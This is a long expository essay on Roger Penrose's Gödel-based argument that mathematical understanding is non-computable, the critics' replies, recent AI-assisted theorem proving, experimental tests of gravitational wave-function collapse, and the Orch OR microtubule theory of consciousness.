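Penrose tried to close this gap in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). His argument ran roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that mathematicians judge truth by following an algorithm. Because they can convince one another with proofs, they must all be using the same one, or equivalent ones.
2. If they could see that this algorithm was valid, they could construct its Gödel sentence and see that it was true, which the algorithm cannot do.
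3. So the algorithm must be too complicated or obscure for anyone to see that it is valid.
4. But mathematicians do not accept results on the authority of rules they cannot understand. They break an argument down into steps that are each simple and obvious.
5. So they are not following an algorithm.

Critics replied that steps 3 and 4 do not conflict, because the rules a mathematician cites in a proof are different from the program, if there is one, that the mathematician's brain runs. A program that nobody could grasp as a whole might lead someone to write a proof in which every line is obvious, just as people can speak in simple sentences without knowing how their brains produce them.

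### The argument from knowable soundness

Penrose restated his case at much greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), using a form of Gödel's theorem that comes from Turing. He numbers all the computations that act on a single number and writes C_q(n) for computation q acting on n. He then supposes that A is a procedure for showing that computations never stop. Given q and n, A stops only when it has established that C_q(n) never stops.

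When A is given the same number twice, A(n, n) is a computation on a single number, so it must be somewhere in the list, say in position k. Then A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation. If this computation stopped, A would have established that it never stops, and A would be unsound. So if A is sound, C_k(k) never stops, but A can never establish this. Anyone who knows that A is sound can work this out.

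Penrose applies this result to mathematicians.

1. Suppose that A captures every method by which human mathematicians can, in principle, establish that a computation never stops.
2. Suppose also that they can know what A is, and know that it is sound.
3. Then they can establish that C_k(k) never stops.
4. A cannot establish this.
5. So A does not capture all their methods, which contradicts the first supposition.

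Penrose concludes that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. This follows from the premises, and Chalmers (1995) accepts it in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. The other critics seem to have accepted it too, since Penrose observes that none of the nine disputed it. But the conclusion still allows mathematicians to be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they cannot know to be sound.

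Gödel himself drew a similarly limited conclusion in a 1951 lecture, which Feferman quotes. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or "there exist absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". A diophantine problem is the question of whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. If the mind is equivalent to some sound system F, then no human could ever prove G(F), though it is true. Mathematicians can translate G(F) into the statement that a certain equation has no whole-number solution, so people could never solve the diophantine problem for that equation.

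Gödel also could not rule out that someone might find a machine that proves exactly what human mathematicians can prove, though nobody could ever prove the machine reliable. The logician George Boolos thought that even Gödel's either-or conclusion needed care, because it is not obvious what it means to call a human mind a finite machine. Penrose wants to establish the first of Gödel's alternatives on its own, so he has to rule out a sound algorithm that people cannot know to be sound.

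### Programs too complicated to understand

Penrose's case against such an algorithm starts from the axioms and rules of a formal system F. If F captures people's reasoning, he argues, they can see that each axiom is true. They can also see that each basic rule is valid, because it is hard to believe that their mathematics depends on rules they would find dubious on inspection. True axioms and valid rules make F sound, so people can know that it is sound.

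Chalmers replies that a program equivalent to a human brain might resemble an artificial neural network, which takes in a statement, processes it in some very complicated way and outputs "yes" or "no". It would not look like a neat list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the program. A person might be unable to tell whether one of these rules was valid, but they would not be relying on anything they found dubious, because they would never have considered it as a rule.

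Putnam makes the same objection with a program as long as the New York telephone directory. He also points out that Penrose considers only programs simple enough for people to grasp fully and programs too large for anyone to write down. Putnam's program falls between the two, because people could print it but could not understand it well enough to say whether everything it proved was true.

Chalmers accepts that people might find out which program they are by examining their own brains, but they would then be using information from outside the program. A system can learn from observation that it is F and then conclude that G(F) is true without contradiction. Penrose would need people to discover by pure reasoning which formal system they are, and Chalmers sees no reason to think that introspection could tell them.

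Penrose answers that a sound but unfathomable algorithm is logically possible but very hard to believe in, because nobody can explain where it would have come from. It would have to correctly answer questions far beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions had no bearing on our remote ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity to understand, and that this capacity is not computational. The evolutionary point is reasonable, but it does not favour Penrose over his opponents. They can agree that natural selection favoured a general capacity for reasoning, which people later applied to set theory, and hold that this capacity is an algorithm.

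Penrose also considers robots that learn mathematics. The finished robot's program might be extremely complicated, but its designers would know the procedures they had used to train it. He argues that they could in principle use those procedures to construct a formal system that generates everything the robot would firmly assert. Even if they could, they would still not know whether the system was sound, because someone can describe a training procedure on a single page without being able to tell whether everything it produces is true.

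### Mistakes and ideal mathematicians

Someone who believes that mathematical understanding is computation can also reply that human mathematics may be unsound. Mathematicians make mistakes, and if their output contains contradictions, Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this argument in *Penrose is Wrong* (1995), citing Alfred Kempe's mistaken proof of the four-colour theorem, the statement that four colours are enough for any flat map.

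Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that part of Kempe's proof was used in the successful 1976 proof. He is concerned with what people could establish in principle, given enough time and care. He also warned that if human mathematical reasoning were unsound even in this ideal form, all of science would be in trouble, since it relies on mathematics.

Chalmers also does not base his objection on human error, but for a different reason. If Penrose's argument failed only because human reasoning is unsound, people would be able to recognise Gödel sentences because of their faulty reasoning, which Chalmers finds implausible.

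The appeal to an ideal limits what the argument can show about real mathematicians. Putnam notes that a program that simulates them would have to be able to revise its conclusions about what it had proved. Such programs exist, but Gödel's theorem does not apply to them in the usual way. He adds that finding the program an actual mathematician's brain runs would be quite different from finding one that describes ideal mathematics. If no program describes the ideal, this is a fact about the standards mathematicians aim at, and it creates no problem for physics.

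Penrose partly concedes the point, allowing that it may seem "not unreasonable" that mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they strive for is not. But he asks how they get closer to that ideal without non-computational access to it. An opponent can answer that they check, criticise and revise one another's work, all of which a fallible program could do. This seems to me the weakest point in his argument from Gödel's theorem to the brain, because he needs a conclusion about a physical organ but his argument concerns an ideal that no such organ attains.

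The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the related difficulty that everything a person says and writes in a lifetime is finite, so some computer program could produce exactly the same output. Penrose replied that by this reasoning no observations could support a theory, since astronomers' data on the solar system are also finite and a computer could simply store them. He added that a program with a stored answer to every possible question would need vastly more memory than a person has, and that whoever supplied the right answers would have needed to understand the questions. This is a good answer to the suggestion that stored answers could explain mathematical ability, but a fallible program that works out its answers would not need to store them.

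### The "I am F" argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which most reviewers missed. Penrose summarised it in a dialogue between a robot mathematician and its designer. The robot learns how it was made, finds that this knowledge leads to a contradiction and goes mad. The argument matters because it does not require anyone to examine F and see that it is sound.

Let "I am F" mean that the system F captures every method of mathematical proof accessible to humans. A mathematician who is shown F, and does not know whether this is true, could reason as follows.

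1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system gives another sound system, so F′ is sound.
4. So G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just shown that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. If F captures all my methods, F can show this too.
6. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ can prove G(F′).
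7. Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other, so I am not F.

The same reasoning applies to any other formal system. Chalmers considered this argument much better than Lucas's or Penrose's earlier ones. On his reading, it would show that nobody can know that they are equivalent to a particular formal system. Neuroscientists could then never discover which program a human mathematician was running, because the discovery would lead to a contradiction. Penrose's mathematician only has to suppose "I am F", not know it, so Penrose draws the stronger conclusion that human mathematical ability is not equivalent to any formal system that people could specify, whether or not they ever came to believe in the equivalence.

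### Can anyone know that their own reasoning is sound?

Chalmers thinks the argument goes wrong in step 2, where the mathematician is certain that their own methods are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, another of the critics in *Psyche*, he argued that this certainty leads to a contradiction even without assuming that the mind is a computer. His proof adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb and concerns a reasoner who can do basic arithmetic and meets four conditions.

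1. If the reasoner can assert a statement, it can also assert that it believes the statement.
2. It knows that it draws simple inferences. If it believes A, and believes that A implies B, then it believes B.
3. It knows that whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
4. It asserts that it does not believe any contradiction.

The reasoner can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". It can then argue: "If I believed S, I would also believe that I believed it. But S is equivalent to my not believing S, so I would believe that I did not believe it. I would then believe a contradiction, which I never do. So I do not believe S, which means S is true." The reasoner has now asserted S, so it can also assert that it believes S, which contradicts its conclusion that it does not.

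The first three conditions seem harmless, so Chalmers blames the fourth. People may be consistent, but they cannot be certain of it in the way Penrose's argument requires. Chalmers concludes that Penrose was wrong to blame the contradiction on the assumption that the mind is a formal system, since a similar contradiction appears without that assumption.

Penrose finds it hard to accept that mathematicians cannot trust their own proofs, since the purpose of a proof is to produce belief. In his view, the paradox arises only when a reasoner makes assertions about every kind of statement, just as set theory runs into contradictions when it allows a set of all sets. He therefore limits his argument to P-sentences. He imagines a reasoner that asserts a P-sentence if and only if it is true. This reasoner can privately believe that all its assertions are true without contradicting itself, because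 the sentence S in Chalmers's proof is not a P-sentence, so the reasoner is not allowed to assert it.

This shows that trust in one's own soundness can be consistent. But no algorithm can identify all the true P-sentences, so Penrose's imaginary reasoner is non-computational from the start. Imagining such a reasoner does not show that humans have the same justified confidence, and anyone who believes the mind is a computer will deny that they do. The restriction to P-sentences also covers only what the mathematician finally asserts. The mathematician still has to reason about whether "I am F" is true and what would follow from it, although "I am F" is not a P-sentence.

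Logicians later examined this weakness formally. Per Lindström argued in 2001 that the new argument was inconclusive. Stewart Shapiro argued in 2003 that Penrose seems to use notions of truth and knowability that apply to all statements, in which case his premises are inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting these notions either make the reasoning invalid or require assumptions that someone who thinks mathematical understanding is computation can reject.

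Peter Koellner gave the most thorough analysis in two papers in 2018. He took the claim that the mind is a machine to mean that an ideal human mathematician and some ideal computer would prove exactly the same statements. Using precise rules for truth and provability, he proved Gödel's either-or conclusion. He also used results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson to show that the simpler arguments of Lucas and Penrose fail to establish that the mind is not a machine. Carlson had proved that a reasoner can consistently know that it is some machine, as long as it does not know which one. The "I am F" argument needs a richer theory, in which truth and provability apply to statements about truth and provability. Koellner constructed one and found that the argument fails there too.

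Someone can reject Penrose's argument and still deny that the mind is a computer. Feferman thought it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen his conviction. His own reason was that mathematicians find proofs through insight, inspiration and rules of thumb, not by working mechanically through the possibilities, and can check the result mechanically only afterwards. He also found several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose accepted them, and both agreed that the errors did not affect the main case.

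Penrose has never relied on the "I am F" argument alone. In 1996 he described the simpler Gödel argument as his real reason for rejecting computation, and asked why people should find it plausible that they are following an algorithm they can never understand. That is a fair question about plausibility, but it is far from a proof that mathematical understanding is not computation.

### Computers that prove theorems

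Penrose's Gödel argument is about whether a single sound program could match everything that mathematicians are able to establish in principle. It is compatible with a computer proving any theorem that has a formal proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026) reports in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that he found it with Anthropic's language model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that allows computers to check mathematics. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof does not affect Penrose's argument, because a program that listed every possible proof in Lean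 would eventually reach this one.

The proof does bear on Penrose's informal claim that a computer cannot do what people do by understanding. In 1996 he wrote that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer without genuine understanding, and that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" of the one in his book. Language models now hold such conversations routinely. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less clear evidence against him because Alpöge guided the work for months, as Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*. But Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The 377 results that OpenAI released in October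 are harder for Penrose to explain, since most came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

A defender of Penrose could say that the computers found these proofs without understanding them. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, which the AI proofs have not done. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it concerns what readers learn from a proof, not how anyone finds one. If computers can discover important proofs without understanding, then people's ability to discover proofs is no longer evidence that their brains do something non-computational.

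Penrose still holds this conclusion. In a 2024 conversation at the XPANSE conference, which FQxI posted in November 2026 as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he explained why he believes that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. He spoke before these proofs appeared, so he was not responding to them. The conversation also covered the collapse of the quantum wave function, where he thinks the non-computable physics will be found.

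## Penrose's rule for quantum collapse and its tests

Penrose thinks understanding depends on non-computable physics, and he looks for that physics in the measurement problem, a gap in quantum mechanics. A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a state that combines several alternatives, such as being in two places. But nobody sees an object in two places at once, and physicists disagree about why.

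In *Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) describe the problem as a conflict between two procedures. Between measurements, a quantum state changes smoothly and deterministically, following the Schrödinger equation. When someone makes a measurement, physicists replace the state with one of the alternatives, and the theory gives only the probability of each. This replacement is called the "collapse of the wave function". But a measuring device consists of the same kinds of particles as the thing it measures, so it ought to follow the Schrödinger equation too and enter a superposition of all its possible readings. Erwin Schrödinger illustrated the absurdity with a boxed cat that dies if a radioactive atom decays. If his equation always holds, the cat ends up both dead and alive.

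Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg treated the quantum state as a device for predicting results. Hugh Everett proposed that every alternative happens, each in its own universe. Other physicists appeal to decoherence, the loss of usable superposition when a system interacts with its surroundings. Penrose objects that decoherence is only a practical tool and does not explain what is real or how an isolated system could collapse. He thinks that collapse is a real physical event and that the Schrödinger equation is only approximately true.

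Penrose is interested in collapse because it has no accepted law, which leaves room for one that no algorithm could reproduce. But he has not derived such a law. In the current version of his proposal, collapse happens at a random moment, and randomness would not help him because a computer can also use random numbers. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that something non-computable may influence which alternative survives, and that random disturbances from the surroundings usually hide this influence. Penrose bases this conjecture on the Gödel argument, not on anything physicists know about collapse. An experiment could confirm his rule for when collapse happens without testing the conjecture.

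### A mass in two places

Most physicists who want to unite gravity with quantum mechanics try to make gravity fit quantum rules. Penrose (2014) argues in *On the Gravitization of Quantum Mechanics 1* that the case for changing quantum mechanics to fit gravity is at least as strong. He calls collapse "objective reduction", and his argument for it goes roughly as follows.

1. According to general relativity, mass curves space-time. A body in one place curves it slightly differently from the same body in another place.
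2. A body in a superposition of two places therefore puts space-time into a superposition of two geometries.
3. In quantum mechanics, a state's energy depends on how the state changes over time. But each geometry has its own time, and there is no exact way to match the two.
4. The energy of the superposition is therefore uncertain.
5. An unstable atomic nucleus also has an uncertain energy, and the greater the uncertainty, the sooner it tends to decay. The superposition should likewise decay into one location or the other.

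The comparison with a nucleus is an analogy rather than a derivation, because ordinary quantum mechanics explains why nuclei decay, whereas Penrose's collapse requires a departure from that theory.

The resulting rule is short:

τ = ħ/E_G

Here τ (tau) is the average time the superposition lasts, in seconds. The constant ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions, in joules. Penrose imagines two copies of the body that start in exactly the same place. E_G is the energy it would take to pull them as far apart as the two locations in the superposition if gravity were the only force between them.

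Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, give the general formula:

E_G = (G/2) ∬ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′

G is Newton's gravitational constant, and δρ(r) is the density at point r in one alternative minus the density there in the other. The formula multiplies the differences at every pair of points, divides by the distance between the points and adds up the results. Physicists disagree about the constant in front of the formula by a factor of 8π (about 25), so lifetimes calculated from the rule are rough.

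In their earlier work, Hameroff and Penrose assumed that conscious moments occur about 40 times a second, so τ is 25 milliseconds. The rule then gives an E_G of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ divided by 0.025). A single photon of visible light has about a hundred trillion times as much energy.

Hameroff and Penrose estimate that an isolated electron could stay in a superposition for thousands of years or more, while a 10-kilogram cat's superposition would collapse in less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. For a dust grain, the lifetime depends greatly on the distance between the two positions. The superposition of a crystal cube a hundredth of a millimetre wide would last for seconds or minutes if its positions differed by only the diameter of an atomic nucleus. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose gave a lifetime of less than a millionth of a second for a water droplet a hundredth of a millimetre in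 radius whose two positions do not overlap. In *Towards an Experimental Test of Gravity-induced Quantum State Reduction* (2007), van Wezel, Oosterkamp and Zaanen expect the effect to become measurable at about the mass and size of bacteria.

These estimates also depend on how widely each particle's mass is spread. If all the mass of a nucleus were at a single point, E_G would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly. Physicists therefore treat the mass as spread over a small distance, R₀. A smaller R₀ makes E_G larger and collapse faster. Penrose sets R₀ equal to the quantum spread in the position of the nucleus. Physicists can calculate this spread for a given material and temperature, so his version has no adjustable number.

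### Diósi's model

The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi proposed the same lifetime in the 1980s, before Penrose. He started from a limit on how precisely anyone could measure a gravitational field. Diósi also supplied an equation for how collapse unfolds, which Penrose did not.

In Diósi's equation, random fluctuations act on all matter all the time, even on objects already in one place. They destroy large superpositions, but they also jostle every particle slightly. This adds energy, so matter should gradually warm up. Charged particles also give off radiation when they accelerate, so ordinary matter should emit faint X-rays and gamma rays.

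Diósi at first set R₀ at about 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a nucleus. Physicists soon objected that this would make the effects too large. A gas would warm by about a ten-thousandth of a degree every second, which contradicts observation. Physicists now usually leave the value of R₀ open and use experiments to limit it.

### The search under Gran Sasso

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, including Diósi, looked for the radiation in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021). Diósi's equation predicts that any matter emits this radiation, so the method had the great advantage of not requiring a heavy object to be put in two places at once.

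The detector was a germanium crystal 8 centimetres wide and 8 centimetres long, inside layers of copper and lead. It stood in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under 1.4 kilometres of rock, which cuts cosmic radiation by a factor of nearly a million. The team looked for photons with energies between 1 and 3.8 million electronvolts. At these energies, the protons in a nucleus radiate in step, so the signal grows with the square of their number. A germanium nucleus has 32 protons, so it should emit 1,024 times as much as a single proton.

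The detector recorded 576 photons in this range in about 62 days of measurement. A computer simulation of the known radioactivity in the apparatus predicted 506. According to Musser (2020), in *One of quantum physics’ greatest paradoxes may have lost its leading explanation*, there should have been about 70,000 if R₀ had the value that Penrose's method gives for germanium. The team's own formula gives roughly twice that number, but either number would have been unmistakable.

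Donadi and colleagues concluded with 95% probability that R₀ is greater than 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. This limit allows for about 110 photons from collapse, so it holds even if collapse produced all 70 photons that the simulation did not predict. Penrose's value for germanium is 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about eleven times too small.

The experiment therefore ruled out Diósi's equation in combination with Penrose's value of R₀. Donadi and colleagues went further and wrote that Penrose's proposal "in the present formulation, is ruled out". To predict radiation from his lifetime rule, they had assumed that collapses occur at random, as radioactive decays do, and had derived an equation equivalent to Diósi's. The assumption was natural, since Hameroff and Penrose had themselves compared collapse to radioactive decay, but Penrose had never adopted the equation. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi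 and other members of the original team, now say that the experiment did not test the lifetime rule.

### Penrose's reply

Penrose told Musser in 2020 that he had never been comfortable with collapses that make particles swerve, because they might change the total energy of the universe. He was working on a new model without heating or radiation. Penrose (2026) explains how the model avoids both in *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*.

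Suppose a body is in a superposition of being on the left and on the right, and it collapses to the left. In special relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. For one fast-moving observer, the right-hand alternative has already disappeared while the left-hand one might still disappear too, which would leave no body at all. Penrose avoids this absurdity by proposing that the collapse also determines the past, so that once it has happened, the body has been on the left ever since the two alternatives separated.

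Both alternatives exist in what Penrose calls "quantum reality" until the collapse. In "classical reality" the body follows a smooth path, so no jump shakes its particles and makes them heat up or radiate. He accepts that this makes collapse appear to act backwards in time.

McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, agrees that experiments have refuted nothing Penrose proposed, but points out that the retroactive model lacks exact mathematics. McQueen thinks it is reasonable to wait for better concepts, because the models with exact equations have problems with radiation and relativity. Penrose's reply is consistent with the Gran Sasso result, and relativity gives him an independent reason for it. But without an equation, nobody can calculate whether his model produces no radiation.

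### Later radiation searches

Two larger experiments have since tightened the limit on Diósi's equation. The team behind the Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium experiment, published its result in 2022. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) set the latest limit in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, using a detector built to find dark matter. They searched for lower-energy X-rays, where radiation from electrons partly cancels radiation from protons, and were the first to account for this cancellation. They found no significant excess of X-rays. Curceanu and colleagues converted the three limits to the same convention.

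| Experiment | Material | Photon energies (thousand electronvolts) | Lower limit on R₀ at 95% (10⁻¹⁰ metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso germanium detector | Germanium | 1,000–3,800 | 0.54 |
| Majorana Demonstrator | Germanium | 19–100 | 0.87 |
| XENONnT | Liquid xenon | 1–140 | 4.5 |

R₀ cannot be arbitrarily large either, because collapse would then be too slow to explain why people never see superpositions. Aprile and colleagues cite calculations that require collapse within a hundredth of a second, about the time resolution of the human eye. For objects a hundredth of a millimetre across, R₀ then has to be less than about 10⁻⁷ metres. Diósi's equation could therefore still be true for values of R₀ spanning a factor of about 200. A larger R₀ is also a problem for Penrose and Hameroff's theory of consciousness if they rely on this equation, because slower collapse means more of the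 brain has to take part.

All three limits assume that the random fluctuations are equally strong at every frequency. If they were weaker at high frequencies, matter would emit fewer energetic photons, and the searches could have missed the effect. Curceanu and colleagues accept this possibility but insist that anyone who proposes it should specify the frequencies and check the proposal against other experiments at the lower ones.

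### Tests with superposed masses

A direct test would put a sufficiently heavy object in two places at once and check whether the superposition outlasts τ. Penrose and three colleagues proposed such a test in 2003, using a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms. According to Donadi and colleagues, this superposition would last between 2 and 13 milliseconds under Penrose's rule.

Times Higher Education describes a version of the test that would be done in space. A half-silvered mirror would send a single X-ray photon along two routes at once. On one route the photon would hit a crystal the size of a speck of dust and knock it sideways by about the width of an atomic nucleus, which would put the crystal in a superposition of having moved and not having moved. Penrose expects the crystal to settle in one position within about a tenth of a second.

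It is hard to combine a large mass, a wide separation and a long enough time. Donadi and colleagues list what physicists had achieved by 2021. Rubidium atoms had each been in two places half a metre apart, but an atom is far too light. Molecules about 25,000 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom had been in superpositions a few hundred nanometres wide, but were still too light. Vibrations in diamond had involved about 10¹⁶ carbon atoms, but the atoms moved by only 10⁻¹¹ metres and the state lasted about a trillionth of a second.

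In *Quantum state reduction via gravity, and possible tests using Bose-Einstein Condensates*, Fuentes and Penrose suggest using clouds of atoms so cold that they share a single quantum state. Fuentes told Musser in 2020 that her team was working towards clouds of 100 million sodium atoms. Such a cloud would still have less than a hundred-thousandth of the proposed mirror's mass.

Small silicon oscillators may be closer to testing the rule. *How Gravity Can Explain the Collapse of the Wavefunction* (2025) presents a related model in which a superposition of about 0.2 billionths of a gram would collapse in about a second. The oscillators now keep their superpositions for only milliseconds. In October 2026, Curceanu and colleagues wrote that a direct test of the lifetime rule still needed better techniques.

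Other physicists plan to test whether gravity alone can entangle two masses, linking them so closely that neither has a quantum state of its own. Aspelmeyer (2026) argues that observing this would rule out current models of gravitational collapse, although a 2025 paper by Trillo and Navascués claimed that it would not.

Penrose's retroactive account would not protect his rule from a direct test, because it changes what happens in a collapse but not how long the superposition lasts. However, Christian argues in *Why the Quantum Must Yield to Gravity* that even if gravity causes collapse as Penrose believes, the energy uncertainty vanishes when Newton's theory of gravity applies exactly. The superpositions in the proposed experiments would then last indefinitely. If Christian is right, an experiment in which no collapse occurred would refute Penrose's formula but not his broader claim that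 superpositions conflict with general relativity.

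## Penrose and Hameroff's theory of microtubules

Penrose proposed in *The Emperor's New Mind* that consciousness depends on quantum collapse, but he could not say where in the brain this collapse happens. Hameroff had argued since the 1980s that microtubules process information. By his account, when someone asked him how his ideas would explain consciousness, he admitted that he did not know, and the person told him to read Penrose's book. Hameroff suggested microtubules as the site of the collapse, and in the mid-1990s the two published the theory of "orchestrated objective reduction", or Orch OR. According to the theory, each moment of experience is the collapse of a superposition spread over microtubules in thousands of neurons.

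Orch OR rests on three claims: that microtubules are involved in consciousness, that quantum effects in them matter, and that superpositions there end by gravitational collapse. Each claim needs separate evidence, because an experiment can support one without supporting the others.

### What microtubules do

A microtubule is about 25 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, and its wall is made of the protein tubulin, usually in 13 parallel columns. Microtubules hold cells in shape and serve as tracks for motor proteins, which carry materials from the cell body to distant synapses, the junctions between neurons. Another protein, tau, sits on the tracks and apparently marks where the motors should unload. In Alzheimer's disease, tau comes loose and forms tangles.

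Most cells take their microtubules apart when they divide. Neurons do not divide, so theirs can last indefinitely. In the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, microtubules run continuously in one direction. In the cell body and dendrites they are shorter and point in both directions, and other proteins link them into networks. Hameroff and Penrose think these networks are well suited to learning and memory.

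Hameroff's early models treated each tubulin as a switch with two states, whose next state depended on its neighbours. A neuron contains about a billion tubulins. If each switched ten million times a second, a single neuron could perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is the usual estimate for the whole brain. This calculation assumes that tubulins switch in this way. Biologists have evidence that microtubules support the cell and guide transport, but this is not evidence that they compute.

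### Why an anaesthetist looked there

Anaesthetics remove consciousness while much of the brain's activity continues. Hameroff and Penrose argue that these drugs act mainly on dendrites and cell bodies and hardly affect an axon's ability to fire. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) also supports looking there, because gamma rhythms come from the electrical signals that dendrites and cell bodies combine, not from firing.

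The more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in oily substances, the less of it a patient needs, a long-known pattern called the Meyer–Overton correlation. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* cites this as evidence that anaesthetics act in oily pockets inside the proteins of neurons. Tubulin has such pockets, which contain rings of atoms whose electrons spread over the whole ring. An anaesthetic molecule that settled among these rings might disturb their electrons.

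Hameroff was also impressed by what single cells can do. A paramecium swims, finds food and mates without any synapses, and its internal skeleton seems to be involved. *Consciousness as an Emergent Phenomenon* adds that anaesthetics inhibit some responses even in slime moulds, which have no nervous system. So these drugs must do something to cells besides blocking synapses, but their effect on slime moulds need not be the one that makes a person unconscious.

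### From superposition to a moment of experience

The theory describes a cycle, which in its original form repeats about 40 times a second.

1. The electrons in a tubulin's rings can shift in either of two directions. According to the theory, they can also enter a superposition of both. The shift moves nearby atomic nuclei by a few femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ metres), about the width of a nucleus.
2. The rings line up along spiral paths around the microtubule, so the superposed tubulins become entangled with one another. The superposition may spread to other neurons through gap junctions, channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells.
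3. Something shields the superposition from its surroundings. Early versions of the theory relied on ordered water, a surrounding gel of the protein actin, and a supply of energy like the one that keeps a laser going.
4. Signals from synapses, together with proteins attached to the microtubules, set the tubulin states before each quantum phase begins. This is the "orchestration". It makes the alternatives in the superposition represent something, such as the two ways of seeing a drawing that could be a vase or a pair of faces.
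5. As more tubulins join in, the gravitational difference between the alternatives grows, until the superposition collapses by Penrose's rule.
6. The tubulins settle into definite states. These affect whether the neuron fires and how its synapses change, and the person sees, say, the vase.
7. The collapse is itself a moment of experience. Disorganised collapses happen everywhere in nature, and Hameroff and Penrose call them "proto-conscious" because they have no meaningful content.

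According to Orch OR, a physical process causes quantum collapse, and conscious experience consists in that collapse. Some physicists once suggested the reverse, that a conscious observer causes the collapse.

To argue that microtubules influence behaviour, Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings from the cortex of awake animals. The voltage at which a neuron fired varied more from one impulse to the next than the standard model of the neuron allows. They suggest that microtubules cause the extra variation. It could be due to some additional factor, but the recordings give no reason to prefer microtubules to more ordinary sources of variation inside the cell.

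Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp asked where in the brain the collapse would take place. In their thought experiment, a person looks at a superposed live and dead cat with one eye while a series of images distracts the other. Hameroff and Penrose objected that the cat's superposition would have collapsed long before anyone saw the cat. They located the decisive events inside neurons in the visual cortex and other areas also identified in ordinary theories. Orch OR does not by itself predict which neurons are involved, so it needs the same search for neural correlates that Crick and Koch began.

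### How much tubulin a moment needs

Hameroff and Penrose calculated how many tubulins have to take part in a collapse that takes 25 milliseconds. Penrose's rule requires a gravitational energy, E_G, of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. They assumed that most of this comes from the displacement of atomic nuclei and treated the nuclei as carbon. Each nucleus then contributes roughly

E_c = Gm²/a

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus (2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms) and a is its radius, which they took to be 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. This comes to about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so the collapse needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. Hameroff and Penrose put that at 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. A tubulin has the mass of about 9,000 carbon atoms, which would make it nearer 4 × 10¹⁰, but a factor of two hardly matters in so rough an estimate.

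Twenty neurons contain 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose suppose that only 0.1% of the tubulin in a neuron takes part, so the event would involve 20,000 neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and so about 10²⁰ tubulins, of which the event would use one in five billion. A slower collapse needs fewer tubulins, and one that takes half a second would need only a billion.

Hameroff and Penrose point out that 20,000 is close to other estimates of how many neurons a conscious perception involves, including Crick and Koch's. The agreement is weak evidence, because the 0.1% is a guess. A guess of 1% would have given 2,000 neurons, and 0.01% would have given 200,000. Hameroff and Penrose defend the 0.1% figure by saying that only a small fraction of the components of a superconductor have to be in a quantum state.

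The calculation is even more sensitive to how tightly each nucleus's mass is packed, which Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge is highly uncertain. Penrose's own method spreads the mass of a germanium nucleus over about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, about 2,000 times the radius used in the tubulin calculation. If the carbon nuclei in tubulin were spread out as much and moved no further than before, the two alternatives would overlap almost completely, and each nucleus would contribute less than a ten-billionth as much energy. A 25-millisecond collapse would then need about three times as much tubulin as the whole brain contains.

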